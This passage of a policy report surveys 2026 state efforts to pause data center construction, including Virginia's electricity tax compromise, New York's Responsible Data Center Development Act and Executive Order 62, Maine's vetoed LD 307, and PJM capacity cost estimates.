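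The dispute held up the state budget for months. On June 22, legislators passed a compromise that keeps the exemption through the two-year budget period and adds a tax on the electricity data centers use. The vote was 23–16 in the Senate and 71–22 in the House (Cardinal News, 2026). The compromise leaves out both the Senate's early end date and the House's environmental standards (News From The States, 2026).

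The new tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million. The tax also covers electricity a data center generates itself, so a company cannot avoid it by building its own power plant.

But the state can keep only $600 million a year and must refund the rest, minus administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what they paid. The industry would reach that cap by using about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant load of around 6.2 GW. Growth beyond that would bring the state almost no revenue, and the tax would work more like a fixed bill that the operators share. Even at the cap, the tax would recover less than 40 percent of what the exemption costs.

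Neither side liked the result. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, said Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". Brennan Gilmore of Clean Virginia, a group that lobbies for renewable energy, said the industry "still received the better end of this deal". The budget also required new noise standards, data collection on energy and water use, and a review of the exemption by a joint subcommittee. WTVR (2026) reports that the subcommittee met in August with Delegate Luke Torian as chair and Senator Louise Lucas, the leading advocate of ending the exemption early, as vice-chair.

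### A longer pause for 2027

In July, Spanberger distanced herself from proposals for a ban (Rowe, 2026). A month later, Republican Senator Glen Sturtevant asked her to use her executive authority to impose an immediate statewide moratorium. Sturtevant (2026) argues that it is backwards to study whether a pause is needed while new projects keep advancing under the current system. He told WHRO (2026) that Northern Virginia had begun rejecting projects and that developers were heading down Interstate 95 toward his district. In September, Spanberger set out new standards, partly to reduce secrecy, but did not order a pause (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026).

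By mid-October, legislators had filed several moratorium bills for the session that starts in January 2027 (Virginia Mercury, *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*, 2026). One came from Perry, who had spent two years backing narrower rules. Her Senate Bill 843 would stop local approvals for three years from July 1, 2027 (Scott, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*, 2026). It would also block state permits for new data centers and the energy infrastructure that serves them (Krishnan, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). HB 1515 would have affected neither. *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (Potomac Local News, 2026) describes the three years as time for Virginia to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and ratepayers.

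## New York: from a three-year bill to a governor's order

New York was the only one of the six states where both chambers passed a moratorium. Democrats held the legislature and the governor's office, as they did in Virginia. But the bill they passed in June 2026 was much milder than the one supporters announced in February, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by early December. The pause now in force comes from an order Hochul issued in July, which sets a higher minimum size for the data centers it covers than either bill did.

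### At least three years and 90 days

Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles announced their bill on February 6 as S9144 in the Senate and A10141 in the Assembly. French (2026), in *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*, described it as a three-year freeze on state and local approvals. Three years was actually the minimum. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026), approvals could resume only 90 days after two state agencies had finished a series of tasks:

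- **The Department of Environmental Conservation** had to study data centers' use of power, water and land, along with their pollution and electronic waste. It then had to issue rules to reduce the harm, no sooner than three years after the law took effect.
- **The Public Service Commission**, New York's utility regulator, had to report within 18 months on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates. After at least three years, it had to issue any orders needed to make data centers pay the full cost of serving them.

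If the bill had become law in June 2026, the pause would have lasted until at least the fall of 2029, around the time Oklahoma's would have ended. It had no latest end date, so it would have continued if either agency had run late. The Oklahoma and Georgia bills might have let construction resume before anyone had acted on the findings. New York's bill avoided this problem because its rules would have been in place first.

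The bill covered any data center capable of using 20 MW or more, and it counted adjoining or connected sites under common control as one. It would have stopped every state agency, county, city and town from approving the siting, construction or opening of such a data center. It exempted only permit renewals and changes to existing permits. A nearly finished data center that still needed a new permit to open would apparently have had to wait.

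Food & Water Watch, which had organized the December letter to Congress, announced the bill under the title *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026). The title's claim is debatable, since Maryland's bill had no size threshold or end date. The group's influence shows in the bill's findings, which repeat the letter's estimate of how much water data centers would need. But Kelles had campaigned for the state's 2022 moratorium on cryptocurrency mines, so the idea of pausing permits during a state study was not new to the sponsors.

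Krueger's bill had one Senate co-sponsor at first, Kristen Gonzalez. By the time of the amended version, 15 more had joined. The amendment extended the rules on electricity costs to the Long Island Power Authority, a public utility. The bill then went back to the Senate's environmental committee.

Hochul had taken a narrower position in January, saying in her State of the State address that data center developers should "pay their fair share for the power they use", according to S&P Global.

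### A new bill in the last week of the session

Budget negotiations ran late in 2026 and left legislators about a week for other policy. To save time, they combined five data center bills into one, as Kelles explained in a newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026). Three of the five were Kelles's, including the moratorium. Assemblymember Didi Barrett contributed the ratepayer protections, and Assemblymember Yudelka Tapia contributed the payments to host communities. The combined bill also included labor rules that came from none of the five bills.

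The resulting bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, cut the pause to one year. Gonzalez introduced it in the Senate on June 1, and Barrett sponsored it in the Assembly. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise with advocates who had sought three years, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Heastie also said legislators had been talking to Hochul's office about the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* reports that Democrats saw a need to respond to voters' concerns before the November election.

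Accounts of the Act differ on its number. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* gives S10642, which matches the text on the legislature's website. S9144 is the separate February bill. LegiScan records that the Senate substituted the identical Assembly bill, A11560, for S10642 on June 4, so the bill awaiting Hochul's decision is formally A11560.

Both chambers passed it that day. The Senate vote was 43–17, according to PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act* and TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*.

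Newsday described the voting as "largely along party lines", but at least two Republican senators must have voted yes, since Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats. One of the Act's 34 Assembly co-sponsors, Anil Beephan Jr., is also a Republican.

### What the Act would pause

For one year from the day Hochul signed it, the Act would stop only one agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, from approving new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Towns and counties could keep issuing their own approvals.

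Like the February bill, the Act exempts renewals of existing permits and changes to them. It also exempts any data center that has started construction by the day it takes effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) does not define what counts as starting construction, so a developer who expected the governor to sign it might clear a site early in the hope of qualifying.

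The definition of a data center also changed. The February bill counted neighboring sites together, while the Act counts facilities together if they are "at the same site". Under the Act, a company with two 15 MW buildings on adjoining lots might be able to argue that neither reaches 20 MW.

The environmental department would have to publish a study of data centers' effects within 18 months of the signing, after at least 120 days of public comment and hearings in at least five regions. If the department took the full 18 months, the pause would end six months before the study came out. The department could then approve a large data center without the study's recommendations, though each project would first need a local hearing.

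That hearing would have to take place at least three months before the department issued a permit, and residents would have to get 30 days' notice. The notice would cover the project's expected energy and water use and every state or local incentive the developer had received or applied for. The developer would pay for the hearing.

### The permanent rules

Most of the Act has nothing to do with the pause and would remain in force after it.

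Electric, gas and water utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class all the costs of serving them. The commission could not approve a utility's next rate change unless the change included the new class, which gives utilities a strong reason to comply. But they would have until June 2030 to put the classes fully into effect, so a data center that opened in 2028 could pay ordinary rates for two years.

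The Act also covers indirect costs that Oklahoma's law might miss. If new demand from large data centers pushes up the market price of electricity, everyone on the grid pays more, including people whose utility serves no data centers. The commission would have to calculate that increase each year and charge it to the data centers. A precise calculation would be hard because fuel prices, weather and plant closures also affect the market price.

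Starting in 2030, data centers of 5 MW or more, including existing ones, would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources. The minimum would rise to two thirds in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040. These data centers would also have to generate as much renewable power on site as feasible. The state would set efficiency goals for data centers as small as 1 MW, and existing ones would have two years to meet them.

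Each new large data center would pay for projects in its host community, such as heat pumps and solar panels for residents, broadband, or drinking water systems. It would also pay for whatever was needed to prevent water pollution and shortages. Residents would help choose the projects, and the commission would decide how much the data center had to provide. The same requirements would apply to expansions that add 20 MW or more.

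Builders of data centers of 5 MW or more would have to pay prevailing wages (the local standard rates for each trade), use apprentices where programs exist, and buy iron and steel made in the United States. Projects covered by a labor agreement with the building trades would be exempt from the wage rule.

These rules probably matter more than a one-year delay to a company planning to operate in New York for decades. The Business Council of New York State focused on them in its memo against the bill. Ken Pokalsky, the council's vice president, warned of "expansive and unworkable mandates" that would harm the economy.

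### Upstate towns, a pipe trades union and the industry

More than 130 data centers already operate in New York, but developers have asked to connect far larger ones. According to the governor's order, data center requests in the state grid operator's interconnection queue totaled nearly 12 GW in May 2026, and more than 8 GW of that had arrived in 2025. At full power, 12 GW of data centers would use as much electricity as nearly 10 million average US households.

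Kelles called the 12 GW total almost double what all the state's households use. The February bill contained a similar claim about 9 GW. Both cannot be right, because if 12 GW is almost double household use, 9 GW is less than one and a half times. As in Georgia and Virginia, developers may never build much of what they have requested.

The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* gives a somewhat lower figure of 9,682 MW from 28 large data centers. This count may be older than the order's. It averages about 346 MW per project, far above the size of a traditional data center.

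Developers have proposed sites in Niagara and Erie counties in the west, Lansing in the Finger Lakes and East Fishkill in the southeast, among other places. Near Oneonta, in central New York, the company Eco-Yotta wanted to rezone more than 150 acres that William Rivera, the town supervisor, described as "pristine farmland". Rivera learned of the plan at a town hall meeting in 2025 and later drafted a 12-month moratorium, which the town adopted in May 2026.

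Rivera's town could pause a project on its own, but many opponents wanted the state to do it. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit that opposes the Lansing project, said that volunteers on local planning boards should not have to face "billionaires and their white-shoe law firms" (Dalban, 2026, *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium*). Becca White had raised much the same worry in Vermont.

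The Act would help such a town only partly. It would hold back a state permit and require the developer to disclose more, but the planning board would still have to make its own decision and defend it in court if the developer sued. The February bill would have spared the board both tasks for at least three years by forbidding the town to approve the project.

Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected only to the pause. Its members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers. "We want these jobs," Nadeau told Dalban, adding that the freeze made no sense. His objection was narrower than that of Maryland's construction unions, perhaps because the Act's wage and apprenticeship rules would benefit union members once building resumed.

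Gonzalez answered that data centers create few jobs for the money they cost and that grid improvements would provide other work. The news outlet New York Focus had reported that a data center with a $77 million subsidy created one permanent job. But Nadeau was talking about construction jobs, which that figure doesn't include.

Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said a statewide moratorium would "send a signal that the state is closed for business", a phrase Boender had also used about ending Georgia's tax exemption. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, describes the pause as "not a blanket freeze".

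### Why Hochul wrote an order of her own

Around the time the Act passed, Hochul sounded reluctant. She told reporters, "This is a local decision for municipalities," though she was looking at the idea "intensely", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. The newspaper attributes her change of position to the Act's overwhelming support among Democratic legislators. She was also running for re-election that fall.

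On July 13, a coalition asked Hochul to sign the Act immediately, in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026). The next day, at an event in Brooklyn, she signed Executive Order 62 instead. This made New York the first state with a pause, since Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April but its governor vetoed it.

Hochul said, "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a member of her administration called the Act complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

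Speed is a fair reason for the order, but it does not explain why Hochul did not also sign the Act, which would have taken effect at once. She may have wanted to change it first. The order let her respond to voters that summer without accepting the permanent rules on rates, renewable power and payments to towns.

### What Executive Order 62 stops

The order pauses discretionary permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation for data centers capable of using 50 MW or more. Discretionary permits are those that officials can refuse or attach conditions to after weighing a project's effects. According to *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026), the department must hold such applications "in abeyance", neither approving nor rejecting them. The pause covers expansions as well as new construction.

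According to Foley & Lardner, the order leaves out:

- **Applications that were already complete.** If the department had declared an application complete before July 14, it continues under the old rules. An application with a document missing that day must wait.
- **Local approvals.** Towns can still rezone land, approve site plans and issue building permits. A project that needs no discretionary permit from the department can go ahead, whatever its size.
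- **Some types of facility.** The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research.

Because complete applications are exempt, one project might now be under construction while a similar one that applied in the same month waits for the state to finish a study. The cutoff protects developers who had done everything the department asked of them, but whether a project met it also depended on how quickly the department reviewed its file.

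Because of the local exemption, the Associated Press headline *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) is too broad. Large data centers that already have their permits can also still be built. It is unclear how many could avoid the department altogether, but there may not be many, because big sites usually have diesel generators for backup power, and those often need an air permit.

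### How long the order lasts

Hochul's office describes a pause of up to one year, as do several law firms, including Kosek and Lee's firm and Thompson Hine in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*. Foley & Lardner, however, finds no fixed deadline in the order and says the pause lasts until the Department of Public Service completes a generic environmental impact statement, a study of the effects of a whole class of projects. On that reading, the year is Hochul's estimate of how long the study will take.

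The pause would end in March 2027 if the study finished then, or in January 2028 if it took 18 months, the time the legislature allowed for a similar study in the Act. That difference matters to anyone who has invested in a site. A year seems optimistic for a study that must cover the grid, water, air quality and host communities and include a public hearing, but Hochul or a later governor could end the pause sooner by revoking the order.

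The order has one advantage over the Act: it links the pause to the study, so permits would not resume until the findings were out. But unlike the February bill, it does not make developers wait for new rules based on those findings.

| | February bill | Act passed in June | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Approvals paused | All state and local | State environmental | Discretionary state environmental |
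| Length | At least three years and 90 days | One year from signing | Until the study is complete, perhaps a year |
| Projects already underway | No general exemption | Exempt if construction has started | Exempt if the application was complete by July 14 |

### Does the order do less than the Act?

DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the Act, and supporters of the Act have focused on data centers between 20 and 50 MW, which only the Act would cover. In late August, Gonzalez urged Hochul to sign it for that reason, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) on the local news site Fingerlakes1.

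The gap matters to a town facing a 40 MW project, which would use about as much electricity as 32,000 households. It also gives developers a reason to plan for just under 50 MW. But projects in the gap probably account for little of the 12 GW in the queue. Projects in the queue average around 346 MW, so most of the requested power must come from sites well above either threshold.

The order is stricter than the Act for some projects and more lenient for others. A 200 MW data center that had broken ground but lacked a complete application for one of its permits would have to wait under the order, while the Act would exempt it because construction had begun. A project with a complete application that had not started building would be exempt under the order but would have to wait under the Act.

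The stronger argument for signing the Act is that only it would set lasting rules. The order states that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large customers need, but its main measures are the permit pause, the study and advice for towns. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to write that advice as a guide to negotiating with developers for benefits such as infrastructure or child care. A town can use the guide to ask a developer for money, but the Act would require the developer to pay.

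A later governor could also revoke the order, while repealing the Act would take another vote of the legislature.

### The campaign for a signature

Legislators kept pressing for the Act after the order. French (2026) reported in late July that they still wanted a role in responding to voters' concerns (*NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). About 200 people gathered at a natural area in Lansing to urge Hochul to sign the Act, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). Hughes (2026) put the Act first among the bills still awaiting Hochul's decision, after a session in which the legislature passed more than 750 (*Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

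*Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reports that Hochul added to her own policy in the meantime, announcing new transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators on September 21. The requirements may address some of the complaints about secrecy, but the Act's hearing rule would go further by making developers face residents in person before the state issues a permit.

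As of early December, Hochul does not appear to have signed, amended or vetoed the Act. A six-month wait is not unusual in New York, because the governor's ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, begin only when the legislature formally delivers it. Foley & Lardner wrote in the summer that the Act was already on Hochul's desk, but the legislature had only passed it, not delivered it.

Governors also have some control over when bills reach them. On November 23, Hochul finished work on 61 bills that she had called up about two weeks before, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). The Act was apparently not among them, because it was still on its way to her on December 2 (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the Act that day.

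By mid-December 2025, Hochul had signed 713 of that year's bills and vetoed 140, according to City & State (2025). She decided many of the best-known ones, including new AI regulations, on the last day she could, and negotiated changes to most of those she signed. The usual method is a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill after legislators promise to pass agreed changes to it. She therefore seems more likely to sign the data center bill with changes than to veto it, and the 20 MW threshold and the renewable power rules are obvious candidates for negotiation.

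The Act exempts any data center that has started construction by the day it is signed, so the delay has given projects between 20 and 50 MW since June to get their permits and break ground. Since July, the order has largely prevented larger projects from doing the same.

If Hochul signed the Act unchanged in December 2026, its pause would run until December 2027 and the environmental department's study would be due in June 2028. Developers would have to comply with both the Act and the order while both were in force. If she vetoed the Act, the order would remain in force and the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

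## Maine and the states that followed

Three months before New York's order, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped approvals for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was running for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24, 2026, because it made no exception for one project at a closed mill.

### What LD 307 would have stopped

LD 307, sponsored by Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport, reached the House in January 2025, nearly a year before the six proposals. It was then a concept draft, a bill with a title but no working text. The energy committee wrote the text in February and March 2026.

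The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred towns and state agencies, until November 1, 2027, from accepting an application for a data center with a load of 20 MW or more, or issuing any approval to develop, build or operate one. This is much broader than New York's Act, which would pause only state environmental approvals.

Some accounts, including Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026), give October 2027 as the end date. That date probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. In early March the committee backed a pause that would have ended 90 days after the 2027 session, likely around October, according to the Portland Press Herald's *No more Maine data centers for now, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee later replaced that formula with a fixed date.

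Ordinary laws in Maine take effect 90 days after the session ends, so the pause would have started in the summer of 2026 and lasted about 15 months. Meanwhile, a council of state officials, utilities and representatives of towns, tribes, labor and environmental groups would have studied data centers and reported by February 1, 2027. Legislators could have written rules that spring, to take effect about when the pause ended.

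### The mill in Jay

The Androscoggin Mill in Jay, in western Maine, closed in 2023. Tony McDonald, one of the site's owners, wanted to turn it into an 82 MW data center, which at full power would use as much electricity as about 66,000 average US households. McDonald told the Sun Journal that the project was different from the hyperscale sites behind AI and was "getting caught up in this big dragnet".

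McDonald said the developers had the permits to begin construction but would need others once they finished. LD 307 also covered approvals to operate, so they could have built the data center and then been unable to open it. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed* quotes McDonald telling town officials in March that the moratorium "would kill this project". The developers of a proposed data center in Sanford made a similar claim about their project. Sachs said the bill would still allow the state's first large data center, at the former Loring Air Force Base.

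Legislators had at least three ways to spare the Jay project. One was a higher threshold, since the 100 MW used in Vermont and Oklahoma would have left it out. Another was in the committee's rival version of the bill, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which set the same pause but let the utility commission exempt individual projects. A developer would have had to show, among other things, that:

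- it already controlled the site when the law took effect;
- it had a binding agreement to connect to the grid, or written confirmation that there was room for the project without upgrades at ratepayers' expense;
- the project would not materially raise other customers' costs or harm local water supplies.

This would have tested the claims about Jay in a formal proceeding and cost about $200,000 for consultants. On March 26, the House voted 80–62 for the version without exemptions.

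The third way was to exempt Jay directly, but legislators rejected this in early April. It was almost certainly the amendment that LegiScan's *ME LD307* records as failing in the House on April 6, by 29–115. Sachs had moved it. The House then passed the bill 82–62, so roughly 50 or more of the bill's supporters must have voted against the exemption. Some of the bill's opponents may have voted against the exemption because Mills was more likely to veto the bill without it.

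### The veto and the failed override

The House voted 79–62 to enact LD 307 on April 14, and the Senate followed that evening, 21–13. Most Democrats voted for it and most Republicans voted against it, though some House members crossed party lines, according to Route Fifty's *Maine is set to ban data centers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes support among Democratic legislators as nearly unanimous.

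In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), Mills agreed that "a moratorium is appropriate" given what had happened in other states, and said she would have signed the bill with an exemption for Jay. She expected the $550 million project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. It would reuse the mill's buildings, water system and electrical equipment, which she thought would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to her in support.

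Budion (2026) reports in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* that Sachs disputed much of this during more than an hour of debate on April 29. Sachs said some of the project's permits were for an earlier plan that was not a data center, and that the energy committee had asked for proof of the claims about water and power but had not received it. She also said town officials learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill, and the Sun Journal likewise describes the Jay proposal as emerging after legislators began considering the ban. Mills had written that the town spent two years on the project, but both accounts could be true if the town spent most of that time looking for any new use for the mill.

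The letters of support look weaker in light of emails the Bangor Daily News later obtained. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* that the developer had solicited letters from local supporters to help Mills justify a veto. The support may still have been sincere, since a town that has lost its mill has good reason to want a new employer.

Among the Republicans who opposed the bill, Steven Foster of Dexter said it was "all about jobs", and Billy Bob Faulkingham of Winter Harbor said data centers were important for national security because the country's enemies would keep building them.

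The override failed in the House, 72–65. It needed 92 votes, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026), and the votes of the 13 absent members could not have changed the result. *Maine Lawmakers Uphold Mills' Surprise Veto of AI Datacenter Moratorium* (Othot, 2026) reports that the vote split largely by party, with a few members of each crossing over. The Senate never voted on the veto, because an override needs both chambers.

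The same day, Mills created a 15-member advisory council by executive order, so Maine got most of the study without the pause. The state also enacted LD 713, which denies two business tax breaks to data centers that start operating after July 2026. The Jay project would presumably lose them too.

Voters in eight Maine towns then approved their own data center bans on November 3, according to *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (O'Connor, 2026). North Berwick's ban is permanent.

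### How many states considered a pause?

The count of six states from early February was soon out of date, but the later counts do not all measure the same thing.

In mid-April, Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026) counted 11 states with bills to "halt or restrain" data centers. Nine days later, Reuters listed a dozen states besides Maine. It included Michigan for a House resolution that called only for a pause on state incentives. Several of the other listed bills had already died.

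ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) counted at least 14 states with moratorium bills by mid-June. Its list includes Missouri, whose bill applied only to St. Louis, and cites Vermont's H.727, which was not a pause, but omits Virginia. The North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a memo for legislators, reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 15 states by July. The memo names 14 of them and leaves out Michigan and North Carolina, although ION Analytics lists moratorium bills in both.

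The combined lists, without Missouri, include 16 states with a bill to pause data centers statewide: the original six, Maine, and nine others. "About 15" is a fair count of the states where someone filed a bill. In most of them, the bill got no further than a committee.

The word "moratorium" causes some of the confusion, because some states also use it for pauses on tax breaks. Oregon suspended one property tax break for new data centers for a year, and Arizona suspended its data center tax credits for three years. Illinois's governor announced a two-year pause on incentives, starting in July. Developers can still build in all three states, but at a higher cost.

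The table gives the terms of five of the later proposals, drawn mainly from Reuters and *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026), a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods.

| State and bill | What it would have paused | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, SF 4298 | State and local permits | Until a year after a utility commission report | Died without a floor vote |
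| New Hampshire, HB 1265 | Construction anywhere in the state | One year | Voted "inexpedient to legislate" |
| South Carolina, H 5286 | State and local approvals, and incentives | Until January 1, 2028 | Still in committee in mid-June |
| South Dakota, SB 232 | Building or expanding hyperscale sites | One year | Tabled in committee |
| Wisconsin, SB 1061 | Operation of data centers | Until the legislature passed rules for them | Died without a floor vote |

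Only South Dakota's bill seems to have been limited to very large sites. Wisconsin's pause, like Maryland's, would have lasted until legislators passed a second law. In Wisconsin, that law would have had to include a statewide planning authority and a ban on passing data centers' energy and water costs to households. Minnesota's pause also had no fixed end, because a late report would have extended it.

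The bills in Michigan and North Carolina were still in committee in mid-June. The July memo also includes proposals in Delaware and Pennsylvania, and does not list either as having failed.

McGuireWoods noted that sponsors came from both parties. It also told developers that Maine had given other states a template and advised them to prepare for more such bills. The firm sells advice on these bills, so it has a commercial interest in predicting more of them, but New York's legislature passed its Act five weeks later.

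### South Dakota leaves the decision to local governments

Senator Taffy Howard, a Republican, proposed a moratorium in South Dakota, a state that Republicans control. Power plant owners, data center developers and the governor opposed it. The governor told senators that planning works best at the local level and that a statewide pause would hold back towns that wanted a data center, according to WTOP's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026). Howard replied that "citizens are asking for this" and that the opponents were all lobbyists. A second bill, HB 1301, which combined a moratorium with rules on who pays for electricity, failed in a House committee.

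Officials elsewhere have also said that data centers are a local matter, but South Dakota put this into law in March with Senate Bill 135, which prohibits the state from preempting or limiting local ordinances that restrict or ban data centers. The law removes the kind of doubt about local authority that stopped a pause in Hood County, Texas. Florida passed a similar protection in May that lets communities set stricter standards or refuse projects.

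Local control does little about electricity rates, as officials in Maryland pointed out, but South Dakota's SB 135 addresses rates separately. It requires utilities to set special terms for data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more, and those customers must repay all the costs of serving them, even if they leave early. Oklahoma's similar law starts at 75 MW, so it excludes many ordinary data centers that South Dakota's covers.

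This combination answers the governor's objection to a moratorium fairly well. It does less for people who live just outside a county that welcomes a large project, because they can't vote there but may still get the noise and power lines. A later legislature could also repeal the protection for local bans.

### Plans for 2027

Only governors appear to have imposed statewide pauses since July 2026. Hochul paused permits in New York, and Greg Abbott paused grid connections in Texas. But legislators in several states plan to try again in 2027, including Virginia, where a proposal for a three-year pause is already on file.

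Maine's attempt is the furthest along. Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat from Ellsworth, has resubmitted the moratorium from LD 307 with the same end date, November 1, 2027. She expects the new governor, Hannah Pingree, and a new legislature to pass it with bipartisan support, according to *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026). The bill leaves out the study council because Mills's council is due to report by January 29. Sophie Warren, a Democrat who moved from the House to the Senate in the November election, has submitted a separate bill to turn the council's main recommendations into law.

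Grohoski's bill is an emergency measure, so it could take effect at once if two thirds of both chambers supported it. The 2026 override attempt fell 20 votes short of that in the House. With an ordinary majority, the law would take effect 90 days after the session, probably around October 2027 and about a month before the pause is due to end. A longer pause would require either many more Republican votes than LD 307 had or a later end date.

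Davis (2026) reports in *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session* that New Mexico state Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat from Mesilla, discussed plans for a 2027 moratorium bill in a July radio interview. Project Jupiter, a large data center, is under construction in the state. Whether a pause would affect it depends on how the bill treats projects underway, the same issue that defeated Maine's bill.

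Colorado legislators are drafting a moratorium on hyperscale data centers while considering tax incentives to attract the industry, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). Two competing data center bills failed there in 2026. Governor-elect Phil Weiser has promised to sign regulation, though that may not include a moratorium. At least 18 Colorado municipalities have adopted their own moratoriums.

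## Do data centers raise power bills, use up water and bring jobs?

Legislators who return to these bills in 2027 will again hear that data centers raise electricity bills and drain water supplies, and that they bring jobs and tax revenue. The evidence is best on electricity. A data center can raise or lower other people's bills, depending on how much it costs the utility to serve it.

### How one large customer changes everyone's rate

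A utility has to pay for its wires and power plants however much electricity it sells, so it spreads these fixed costs over its sales. Take a utility with $1,000 million in fixed costs a year and annual sales of 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh). It charges $100 per MWh. A data center then adds 2 million MWh a year, a constant load of about 230 MW. If the utility had to build nothing for it, the average rate would fall to about $83. Usually it has to build something, and the result depends on the yearly cost of those upgrades:

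| Yearly cost of upgrades | Average rate per MWh | Average rate if the data center later closes |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | About $92 | $110 |
| $200 million | $100 | $120 |
| $400 million | About $117 | $140 |

The break-even point is $200 million because the data center pays that much at the old rate. If the upgrades cost less, the difference helps pay for the existing grid. An average US household would save about $88 a year in the first case and pay about $176 more a year in the last. The right-hand column shows that even the cheapest upgrades raise everyone's rate if the data center leaves early. This is why so many of the 2026 bills dealt with early departures.

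The example assumes that all customers pay the same average rate, and it leaves out fuel. Regulators can set different rates for different customers. If they made the data center pay the whole $400 million, its rate would be $200 per MWh and everyone else's would stay at $100. A discount for the data center can raise other customers' rates. If the upgrades cost $100 million and a special contract let the data center pay only $80 million in total, other customers would pay $102 per MWh instead of $92. Fuel matters too, because a large new load can force the grid to run more expensive power plants, which raises the market price for everyone.

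### What data centers have added to costs in PJM

PJM, the grid operator that covers Maryland and Virginia, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. It normally buys this capacity three years ahead, based on its own forecast of demand. When the forecast grows faster than the supply of power plants, the price can jump. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) gives the auction price per megawatt per day as $28.92 for the year that began in mid-2024 and $269.92 for the next. Prices in the three auctions since then were all between $325 and $334, and would have been higher without temporary price caps.

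Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimated how much of this was due to data centers by comparing actual costs with what they would have been without data center demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46 percent of the charges. Data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW over the same four auctions.

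Customers may not pay all of the $16.4 billion. PJM pointed out that the auction price does not affect power that utilities supply themselves or buy under separate contracts, according to Power Magazine. The monitor's figures for the wholesale cost of power are a better guide to bills. In the first half of 2026, that cost averaged $114.50 per MWh, of which $11.11 came from the effect of data centers on capacity charges. If utilities passed on the full $11.11 evenly, the average household would pay almost $10 a month for it.

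Data centers do not explain most of the recent increase, at least on these figures. The wholesale cost rose by about $38 in a year, from $76.16 in the first half of 2025, and over $23 of that rise was the cost of energy itself, which spiked in January. But the monitor counted only capacity charges, so its estimate leaves out whatever data centers added to energy and transmission costs, as the trade publication Utility Dive (2026) notes.

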